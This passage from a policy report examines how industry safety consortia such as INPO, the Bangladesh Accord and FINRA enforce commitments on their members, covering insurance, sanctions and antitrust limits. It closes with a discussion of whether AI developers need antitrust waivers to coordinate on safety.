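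If a plant did not improve, INPO watched it more closely and arranged help from other utilities, which might lend it experienced staff. If managers still did not respond, INPO could take the problem to the chief executive and then to the company's board. Wallace (2011), who was a senior executive at a company that owned nuclear plants, says in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that this pressure led to changes in executive leadership. Ellis testified that INPO also persuaded operators several times in its first fifteen years to close a plant or delay starting it until they had dealt with a safety problem.

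INPO's strongest threat is to involve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close. The two organisations met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. Utilities could expect INPO to keep its assessments from the public but, according to Stoneturn Consultants, NRC staff read them to check that the NRC had not missed anything.

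INPO now also monitors plants continuously between visits. In Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive says that all its stations began reporting the same data about three years earlier. INPO sorts the stations into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70% are in the category that needs the least, and INPO wants to raise this to 90% by 2030.

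### How a poor grade costs money

Plants with worse grades also pay higher insurance premiums. The owners insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that covers plant damage, decontamination costs and losses from interrupted power production. NEIL's staff may visit INPO's offices at least once a year to look at the grades, but they cannot take copies.

A utility cannot easily avoid this penalty by resigning from INPO. NEIL requires a plant owner to be an active INPO member or to show how it will arrange equivalent oversight. In 2011 the oil spill commission reported that no owner had ever tried the alternative to membership, and that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing insurance from an owner that left INPO. Ellis described the rule more strictly, saying that NEIL required INPO membership and that every nuclear plant had to carry NEIL's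 insurance.

In the six-firm example, a large fine was hard to collect because a member could resign rather than pay it. NEIL's rule largely removes that option, because a utility that left INPO could lose its insurance.

The commission calls the financial incentive "tremendous" but does not say how much a poor grade raises premiums. The increase may be small compared with the cost of repairing an old plant, and if so, the possible loss of insurance matters more.

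### Paying for another company's accident

NEIL covers the owners' own losses. The federal Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay for harm to the public. In *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), then chair of the NRC, approved a long report to Congress on the Act.

Under the Act, the owner of a large reactor buys ordinary liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, up to a maximum for each reactor. They pay after the accident, so these contributions are called retrospective premiums.

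Suppose the limit were $100 million per reactor and there were 95 reactors. A severe accident could then cost the owners a total of $9.5 billion. A company with ten reactors would pay $1 billion of that, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant.

Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. But the Act also weakens an owner's incentive to run its own carefully. In the example, a company with one reactor would pay only about 1% of the shared bill for an accident it caused. It would still lose its plant, but others would pay for much of the harm to the public. Owners who share a bill this way have good reason to want inspections.

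The Act does not make utilities support INPO, because a utility would owe the same amount whether or not it was a member. Utilities also shared liability before Three Mile Island, although the sums were much smaller, but officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities did not inspect one another until the accident pushed them to do so.

### Peach Bottom

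INPO's best-known use of its powers was against the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response, so it followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, called standards at the plant "unacceptably low" in one letter to the company's chairman. A chronology by the watchdog group TMIA mentions 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. Pate also feared that poor control of radioactive material might spread contamination beyond the site.

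None of this fixed the plant's problems. On 24 March 1987, an NRC regional office received a report that control-room operators had been seen sleeping on duty. A week later, the NRC ordered the company to shut one of the two reactors within 36 hours; the other was already closed for refuelling.

The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order, but the NRC mentioned only the new information about the operators in its notice. INPO had been complaining for more than two years by then, but the plant stopped only when a regulator with legal powers ordered it to.

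INPO had more influence over what happened next. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart the plant, INPO assembled an industry panel, which condemned it as seriously flawed. Pate wrote of a "major breakdown in the management of a nuclear facility". The company's president resigned on 3 February 1988, according to TMIA (2019), and several other senior executives lost their jobs.

By this time, INPO's criticism had become public. Pennsylvania cited INPO's report in a letter asking the NRC to hold public hearings before letting the plant restart. It is therefore hard to tell how much pressure from other utilities contributed to the executives losing their jobs, compared with the closure and the publicity.

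In the *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), NRC staff also criticised plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the operators' inattentiveness. The commissioners allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

The closure cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Other utilities could see that ignoring INPO might cost a company heavily, even though INPO itself had not imposed the cost.

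### Did INPO make the plants safer?

Nuclear plants ran much better after INPO's founding. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have generated at full power and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010, it produced over 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it, but every nuclear utility belonged to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, owners gained experience with their reactors, and equipment improved. Any of these changes could have produced better results without INPO.

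Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so avoiding seven a year would save a plant about $70 million. Camacho also reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports INPO's claims, but the finding depends on the researchers' assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

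Rees's book is better evidence of how INPO applied pressure than of how much it improved safety. INPO did not cooperate with him, so he relied on its documents held by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that owns nuclear plants and has to release records on request. According to Stoneturn Consultants' summary of his findings, INPO's board consisted of industry executives but rarely overruled the staff, and INPO raised its standards as plants improved. Both findings suggest that INPO had some independence from the companies that pay for it.

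The performance figures are also a poor guide to the risk of the worst accidents, since a plant can run steadily for years while a dangerous fault develops unnoticed. By 2025 the NRC's own ratings no longer distinguished between most plants, because 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top category, according to Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* (2026).

### Davis-Besse and the case against secrecy

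In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. According to Stoneturn Consultants, reviews by the NRC, the plant's operator and Congress's audit office all concluded that the NRC and the plant could have prevented the near-disaster by following established procedures.

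INPO had not prevented the corrosion either. The damage took years to develop, and INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams had probably visited while it was happening. Peer inspectors may overlook a problem that their own plants also treat as routine.

At a 2004 Senate hearing, Senator George Voinovich asked why the NRC did not regulate safety culture, meaning how seriously a company's managers and workers take safety in their daily decisions. The NRC's chairman replied that regulating it would come too close to managing the plants. INPO can examine management more freely because its members have agreed to let it. It later expanded its work on safety culture.

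INPO's secrecy makes its inspections hard for outsiders to judge. INPO fought the campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its reports confidential, and won in 1993. The industry had rejected only one of the Sillin group's recommendations, which was to publish the names of the best plants and those needing special attention. In 1992, the National Research Council also recommended publicly naming persistently poor performers and threatening them with the loss of their insurance.

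INPO argues that staff would be less open with inspectors if the public could read the reports. This is a good reason to keep interviews private but a weaker one for hiding the grades. Stoneturn Consultants suggest that the utilities publish INPO's findings themselves, and think this would make INPO more powerful.

Companies already publicise good grades. In the press release *Palisades' Safety Leadership Team Established in Preparation for the Plant's Restart* (2026), Holtec International mentions that a plant previously run by its new nuclear chief had achieved "an INPO 1 rating". But when a company doesn't publicise a plant's grade, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a 2 or a 4.

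The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO's members have an interest in finding dangerous plants, since they would all suffer from an accident, but they have less interest in letting the public know how many there are.

### Newcomers and a less active regulator

INPO now faces companies that did not live through Three Mile Island and have little in common with the old utilities. In April 2026, nine companies were taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new types of reactor. Camacho found that only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year.

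An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. POWER (2026) reported that Aalo's test reactor had started a self-sustaining nuclear reaction by mid-July. The Department of Energy had authorised the reactor, so Aalo could start it without the NRC's usual process for commercial plants.

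These companies may not be free-riding. Some have only designs, and INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors. But an accident at a small test reactor could still damage the reputation of every nuclear operator, including those that have paid for INPO's inspections for decades.

The newcomers also compete with one another over new designs. Gallier reports that INPO has been drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it can talk to them without exposing their secrets. INPO did not have this problem with the older utilities, which mostly ran similar reactors.

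One company with a new reactor design has joined INPO. On 21 July 2026, TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) announced that INPO had accepted the company as an operating member for the plant it is building in Wyoming. Others may follow when they need insurance or a licence. Insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor, and companies seeking a conventional NRC licence must meet a federal training rule. Existing plants meet that rule through an accreditation process run by INPO.

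In February 2026, NRC staff proposed changes that could cut the annual hours of direct inspection at a typical plant by 38%, according to Nuclear News. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections, arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. He told Camacho that INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the NRC's. Nuclear News reported that Nieh began working at INPO in June 2024, on loan from a utility, so he knows it well but is a less independent judge of it.

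Utilities heed INPO's warnings partly because the NRC can act on them, as it did at Peach Bottom. Fewer routine NRC inspections might do little harm while INPO is working well, but if the NRC relies more on INPO and loses some of its own ability to find problems, utilities may have less reason to fear either of them.

### An INPO for offshore oil?

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed eleven workers in 2010, the oil spill commission recommended that the offshore oil industry create a safety institute modelled partly on INPO. The institute would send its own staff, along with experts on loan from members, to inspect companies. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their directors and insurers.

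The commission insisted that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API) and its lobbying. API responded to the commission's report by announcing a deepwater safety programme that would use independent auditors, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog. But when API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, it kept the center within its own organisation.

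INPO's reviews matter to utilities because the results go to the chief executives' meeting, affect insurance premiums and can lead to action by the NRC. An outside auditor may be as good as a team of peers at finding faults, and has less reason to be lenient because the company under review won't later inspect the auditor's employer. But an audit programme without similar consequences would be closer to Responsible Care.

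The two industries also differed in ways that made INPO's sanctions harder to copy.

| | US nuclear power around 2010 | US offshore oil around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 26 utilities at 66 fixed sites | Global companies and small independents, with rigs that move |
| Competition | Limited, since utilities mostly served their own regions | More direct |
| Technology | A few well-known designs and few secrets | Varied, with much that companies wanted to keep private |
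| Regulator | Detailed control of design and operation | Weaker, and short of technical expertise |
| Insurance | A mutual insurer that saw every plant's grade | No equivalent, and the largest companies could insure themselves |
| Harm to the public | All reactor owners shared the cost of a severe accident | The companies responsible paid, with a $75 million limit on some damages |

The difference in insurance is especially important because a company like BP could pay for a major accident without an insurer. Threatening to cancel its insurance would have had little effect, although the same threat might have worked on a small independent producer.

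Oil executives also worried that working together on safety would expose them to antitrust claims. The Oil & Gas Journal observed that this was less of a problem for regulated utilities. An offshore institute would also have to examine contractors as well as oil companies. On the Deepwater Horizon, mistakes by BP, rig owner Transocean and cementing contractor Halliburton all contributed to the disaster.

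The government could have offset some of these differences. It controls access to the oil beneath federal waters and, as the commission pointed out, had the power to let only members of a safety institute drill there. A company expelled from the institute would then have lost its access to the oil, and even the richest companies could not have made up for that loss by insuring themselves.

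## Which penalties have worked, and which may competitors lawfully impose?

INPO can escalate in steps from a private briefing to a call to the regulator. Most consortia have fewer steps, because their members can resign and US antitrust law limits what competitors may jointly do to another firm.

A penalty deters only if someone can detect the breach and someone is willing to take on the burden of punishing it. The table lists six penalties, roughly from mildest to harshest.

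| Penalty | Who must observe the breach | Who bears the cost of punishing | When the threat is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private criticism | The consortium's staff or other members | The critics, who risk a quarrel | When executives care what their peers think |
| Publication of names | The consortium, with evidence it can defend in public | All members, if outsiders blame the whole industry | When customers, investors or regulators act on the news |
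| Loss of privileges | Whoever supplies the benefit | Members that lose the offender's help in return | When the offender cannot easily get the benefit elsewhere |
| Fines | An official or panel whose finding the member accepts | Whoever has to collect the money | When the member has paid a deposit or cannot leave |
| Binding arbitration | An arbitrator, using the complainant's evidence | The complainant, at least at first | When a court will enforce the decision |
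| Expulsion | The other members, or a panel they trust | The remaining members, who lose the firm's contributions | When they can manage without the firm, or it cannot trade without membership |

Private criticism needs the least proof, so a consortium can use it early and often. It got the attention of nuclear executives but did not make chemical companies cut their emissions. The nuclear executives also knew that their insurer would see the grades.

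Publishing names works best when outsiders can see the conduct, as with advertising. Pitofsky (1998), in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, described the complaints system that the US advertising industry started in 1971. Consumers and competitors report misleading advertisements to a body that investigates them and publishes its decisions. If an advertiser refuses to comply, the body often refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Pitofsky chaired. The system had handled more than 3,500 cases by 1998, and in a clear majority the advertiser had voluntarily dropped or changed the advertisement.

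This is a good record, but an advertiser gives up little by changing a campaign that would soon have ended anyway. Its competitors also do much of the detection, since they watch its advertisements and gain if it has to withdraw them, whereas competitors cannot see a company skip a safety test.

A consortium can take away a committee seat or access to members-only data without the offender's cooperation, but it can't collect a fine unless the offender pays.

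### Starting with a small penalty

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. The lasting ones tended to use what she called graduated sanctions, with small penalties for first or minor offences and larger ones for serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common land and could demand cash or sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. Villagers who kept offending risked ostracism and eventually banishment.

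Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule if they believe others are following it. When guards catch someone, the offender learns that cheating gets noticed, and the neighbours learn that they are not the only ones obeying. A heavy fine could do more harm than good if the offender broke the rule in an emergency, because resentment might make that person less cooperative later.

Small penalties also do less damage when accusations are unreliable. In the six-firm example, cooperation is worth 80 to a firm. With a one-in-ten chance each year of a false accusation, that value falls to about 42 if the accusation ends cooperation for good, but only to 78 if it leads to a fine of 2. But a fine of 2 will not deter a firm that gains 7 every year by withholding, so the penalties have to rise quickly for repeat offenders.

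A small fine can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of extra childcare. A company might treat a small fine for a late safety report in the same way.

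Ostrom's villagers also lived beside the people who punished them and could rarely move away. Companies that can resign may leave before they face the harsher penalties, so graduated sanctions work best in a consortium whose members have some other reason to stay.

### Expelling a large member

Expulsion can hurt the remaining members more than the breach did. Suppose a large company has promised a consortium five contributions a year but delivers only four. As in the six-firm example, each contribution is worth 3 to every other member, so each of them loses 3 from the breach. If they expel the company and it stops contributing altogether, each loses another 12. The company knows that they would therefore rather tolerate the breach than expel it.

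By contrast, the other members lose nothing by expelling a firm that contributes nothing. A consortium may therefore be strict with small members and lenient with the large ones whose conduct matters most. Expelling the large company makes sense if excusing it would lead other firms to withhold more than four contributions in total. That is possible in a big consortium but unlikely in one with six members.

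A threat to suspend a company's vote or its access to some data is more believable than a threat to expel it, because a suspended company can keep contributing. The consortium could also let an outsider who does not depend on the company's contributions decide whether to punish it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh let outsiders take a member to binding arbitration. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The next month, clothing brands began signing the Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

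The brands did not own the factories, so they contributed by using their influence as customers. They had to make suppliers accept independent inspections and carry out repairs. They also had to negotiate prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. If a factory refused to cooperate, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives heard complaints against signatories. Either side could take the committee's decision to arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result. The agreement lasted five years, so a brand could not resign to escape a complaint.

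In 2016, the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, and the tribunal closed the cases in 2018. In a settlement announced that January, one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million going to repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund that supports workers. The brands' names remained confidential.

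The $2 million came to at most about $13,000 per factory, a small sum for a multinational brand. But the unions got money from a member that presumably had not wanted to pay, which has happened in few other voluntary programmes. Confidentiality probably weakened the deterrent, because it protected the two brands' reputations.

The unions were better placed to complain than competing brands would have been, because they represented the people at risk and had no lapses of their own that a brand could expose in return. The Accord also published inspection reports and repair deadlines, so the unions could see which factories were behind schedule without relying on the brands.

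Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival to the Accord, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in July 2013. Gap had objected to the legal liability the Accord might create. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that did not make repairs. It required members to pay dues and could expel them, but unions did not sign the agreement and could not take a brand to arbitration under it.

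When the Alliance closed in 2018, it said its factories had completed 93% of required repairs. The Accord was reporting broadly similar progress. These figures give little support to the idea that binding arbitration led to more repairs, but the comparison is imperfect. Each body reported on its own work, and many factories supplied brands in both, so the Alliance may have benefited from pressure by the Accord.

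Both bodies threatened factories with the loss of their main customers, and that threat may have done more to get repairs made than any threat to the brands. Arbitration was meant to keep brands paying and pressing for repairs after public attention had moved on. There were two cases in five years, but that count leaves out any brands that arbitration influenced without a formal complaint.

### FINRA

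The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, regulates US brokerage firms. It can fine or expel them and bar individuals from working for any member. Federal law requires most firms that buy and sell securities for the public to belong to it, so a brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to leave the business. Exceptions include some firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to, and a person barred by FINRA may still be able to sell insurance.

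This makes large fines possible. In 2021, FINRA fined the share-trading company Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million to customers. If a purely voluntary body had demanded $57 million, the company would probably have resigned instead of paying.

FINRA still relies on its power to exclude firms to make them pay fines. Its predecessor expelled a brokerage called Fiero Brothers and fined it $1 million, which the firm did not pay. FINRA sued to collect it, but in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had no authority to sue for its disciplinary fines. Firms that want to stay in business pay because FINRA can suspend them if they don't, but it has little leverage over a firm it has already expelled.

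A body that can put a firm out of business also needs supervision. FINRA members can appeal its decisions internally, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial regulator, and finally to a federal court. In 2024, at an early stage of a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Commission had a chance to review the decision. The law that keeps firms in FINRA may therefore also slow its punishments.

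An industry body with the power to punish its members may use it against only some kinds of misconduct. In an article in Regulation (2003), the legal scholar Adam Pritchard argued that stock exchanges have a strong incentive to fight fraud and insider trading, because investors who fear being cheated trade less and the exchange's members then earn less. He argued that exchanges have much less reason to stop executives from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, since this has little effect on trading. A safety consortium might similarly be strict about accidents that frighten customers but ignore hazards that affect only outsiders.

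### When firms keep their promises

Government inspection can make self-regulation more effective even when the industry has no strong penalties. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations under a government policy that offered lower penalties to companies that policed themselves. Short and Toffel treated self-reporting as a commitment to self-regulation and examined whether the plants' compliance then improved.

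Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat from regulators or had a poor record of obeying the law.

Surveillance helped while threats did not, possibly because an explicit threat attracts promises from companies that only want the threat to go away, whereas surveillance continues after they have made the promise. If so, an industry that forms a consortium to head off a law may recruit the firms least likely to do the work.

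The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between the plants may explain part of the pattern. The promises it covers were also made to a regulator rather than to competitors. Still, it helps explain why Responsible Care had so little effect on emissions not restricted by law.

### When punishing a rival becomes an illegal boycott

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge legitimate collaborations under the more lenient "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that wins an antitrust case can usually recover three times its losses, so members risk large damages if they misjudge which rule applies.

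The Fashion Originators' Guild of America used many of the enforcement methods that a safety consortium might want. Its members designed women's dresses and wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying them. They refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent people into shops to look for copies, audited its members' books and fined those that broke the rules.

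In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled that the Guild's members could not use a boycott to suppress competition, even if they believed copying was wrong. The court also objected that the Guild was acting like a private government, with its own tribunals and punishments. Pitofsky thought the court would probably decide the case the same way today, but doubted that such sweeping language should apply to all self-regulation.

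The Guild's members were trying to exclude competing manufacturers. The brands in the Bangladesh Accord also agreed to stop buying from certain companies, but those factories were their suppliers rather than their rivals, and a factory could win back its customers by making repairs. These differences make the brands' boycott easier to defend, though a court could still rule against it.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a penalty imposed by an exchange that had legal duties to regulate its members. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to the exchange's member firms. The exchange told those firms to disconnect him and refused to explain why.

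The court said this would ordinarily have been an illegal boycott. The exchange's duty under federal securities law to regulate its members might have justified the order, but not when the exchange had given Silver no notice, explanation or hearing. Without a record of the reasons, nobody could tell whether the exchange was protecting investors or hurting a competitor.

The court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the north-western United States had formed a cooperative to buy stock together. They expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but no longer received a share of the profits, which had made its supplies cheaper.

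The court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. Pacific first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed and could not get elsewhere. Buying cooperatives often lower costs, and they need rules to work, so expelling a member does not necessarily harm competition.

The court also held that antitrust law does not generally require a hearing. Silver had been entitled to one because the exchange relied on its regulatory duties to excuse conduct that would otherwise have been illegal. Whether a group holds a hearing does not determine whether its boycott or expulsion is legal.

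Fair procedure is still useful because it helps a consortium prove that it acted for a legitimate reason. Debra Valentine, who was the FTC's general counsel, pointed out that written reasons let members and courts see what the body decided and why. Having to give reasons also discourages members from acting in bad faith, and a hearing may settle the dispute without a lawsuit.

A procedure must also prevent interested firms from controlling the result. Valentine describes a case in which a maker of plastic electrical conduit asked a fire-safety association to approve its product. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 new members just to vote against it, and won by 394 votes to 390. The association's code was formally only guidance, but many states had written it into law, so the vote could keep plastic conduit off building sites. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that the vote-packing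 did not qualify for the legal protection companies have when they lobby the government.

Publishing names carries much less legal risk than a boycott. According to Valentine, an association can normally publicly identify members that ignore its voluntary guidelines, because any harm comes from customers' reactions to accurate information. If members also agree not to deal with the offender, they, rather than customers, decide whether it loses business.

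### Research ventures and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research or production together. Courts must judge these joint ventures by the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the government within 90 days of its founding agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount.

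The Act covers joint testing and sharing research results, which are much of what a safety consortium does. But it does not generally protect an agreement that restricts a member's research outside the venture. It could cover companies that study a hazard together, but not their promise to stop independently developing a dangerous product.

In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards through open and balanced procedures, with a right of appeal. The protection covers the organisation's own work on standards but not the companies that take part, so a member that rigged a vote could still face a claim for triple damages. Holland & Knight conclude that these laws would only partly protect AI companies that agreed to slow development.

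### A member fails its audit

Suppose the members of a consortium exchange confidential reports of dangerous flaws in their products. An outside auditor finds that one member has skipped some required tests, and the others stop sending it reports until it passes another audit.

This penalty is an agreement between competitors to withhold something from a rival, so the Sherman Act applies. But it supports a legitimate project, since members have good reason not to share sensitive reports with a company that is careless about safety. It is therefore more like the expulsion from the stationers' cooperative than the dress designers' boycott.

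Whether the exclusion is lawful depends largely on how badly the company needs the data. If it can do its own tests or buy similar reports elsewhere, a court would probably judge the penalty under the rule of reason and might well allow it. The legal risk is higher if the members control most of the market and nobody else has the information.

This creates a conflict between deterrence and legality. In the six-firm example, the consortium had to withhold nearly half the benefit of the others' contributions to stop a member from leaving. Withholding more valuable data is a stronger deterrent, but it also strengthens the excluded company's claim that it cannot compete without that data.

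Singh makes a similar criticism of Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies that Anthropic gave access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. Members can use the model to find and fix security flaws before their rivals can. Singh warns that a court could see this as a concerted refusal to deal, possibly illegal per se, and notes that it is unclear how companies qualified. A clear rule that applied to every member, such as passing an audit, would be easier to defend.

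To reduce its legal risk, the consortium could tell the company which test it failed and let it appeal to someone independent of its competitors. It could withhold only the data that a careless recipient might leak, and readmit the company as soon as it passed. Continuing to send the company urgent warnings would also help in court and might prevent an accident that damaged the whole industry.

The members should not ask cloud-computing providers or customers to stop dealing with the company. They would then be trying to drive a competitor out of the market, much as the Guild did, rather than just withdrawing a membership benefit.

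### Do AI developers need a waiver?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models until safety research could catch up. He proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. He wrote that some of this would need government support, such as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

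OpenAI disagreed about the need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need one for those talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety rather than a general slowdown.

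Both companies may be right, because they were partly discussing different activities. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing information about attacks and flaws in AI models to sharing cybersecurity warnings. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of such warnings was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on when to release models or how fast to improve them is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

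A safety motive may not be enough to make an agreement of this kind lawful. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which they had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. But there were more direct ways to keep buildings safe than banning price competition. Pitofsky thought that refusing ever to consider safety would go too far. AI companies could argue that some hazards come from the speed of development itself, though no court had accepted that argument when Amodei made his proposal.

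Antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. Mondaq also reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety was already legal and so needed no exemption.

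*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Smaller technology companies questioned whether the exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Their worry is reasonable because a joint decision that a model is too dangerous to release could also protect the sales of its competitors.

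Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs also claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

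Supporting the same idea in public does not prove that companies agreed to carry it out, and a company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down. But the suit shows why official reassurance may not satisfy the companies. Agency guidance can influence a court, but it does not stop a customer or competitor from suing.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already proposed a much narrower antitrust exemption than one for a general slowdown. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate had not begun debating the bill on the floor by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry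 Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. Congress extended the law only until 11 December 2026. The exemption does not cover some information that AI developers might want to share, such as evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

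Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber published selected comments rather than a vote count, so it is hard to tell how large the majority was.

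The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. In the meantime, a consortium can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge them. Singh notes that the department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together on protective equipment. A letter makes later enforcement less likely but does not rule it out.

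A consortium that plans to punish its members should include the penalties in its request for permission. Asianet Newsable describes the Banks–Schiff proposal as covering information sharing, which may not allow competitors to agree to withhold warnings as a penalty.

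## Which benefits of membership keep firms contributing?

A benefit keeps firms in a consortium only if they lose it by leaving, and it deters shirking only if it depends on what they contribute. In the six-firm example, a loyal member of the full group nets 8 and a firm that leaves nets 15. If the consortium also gives each member something worth 7 that outsiders cannot get, a firm no longer gains by leaving. But a member that secretly withholds its contribution also receives the extra 7, so it nets 22, compared with 15 if it contributes.

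The consortium has to cut off members that don't contribute, because a larger benefit doesn't deter shirking if shirkers get it too. If the consortium catches one breach in four, the benefit must be worth 28 to deter shirking, the same as the fine in the earlier calculation.

The nuclear industry's insurance discounts meet this condition because they depend on a plant's grade, but a trade association's lobbying usually doesn't. Firms also stay for reasons other than private benefits, as Lenox found in the chemical industry.

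### Information in return for information

Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a group of competing security companies, must share attack data every day to see what the others have shared. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started it informally in 2014.

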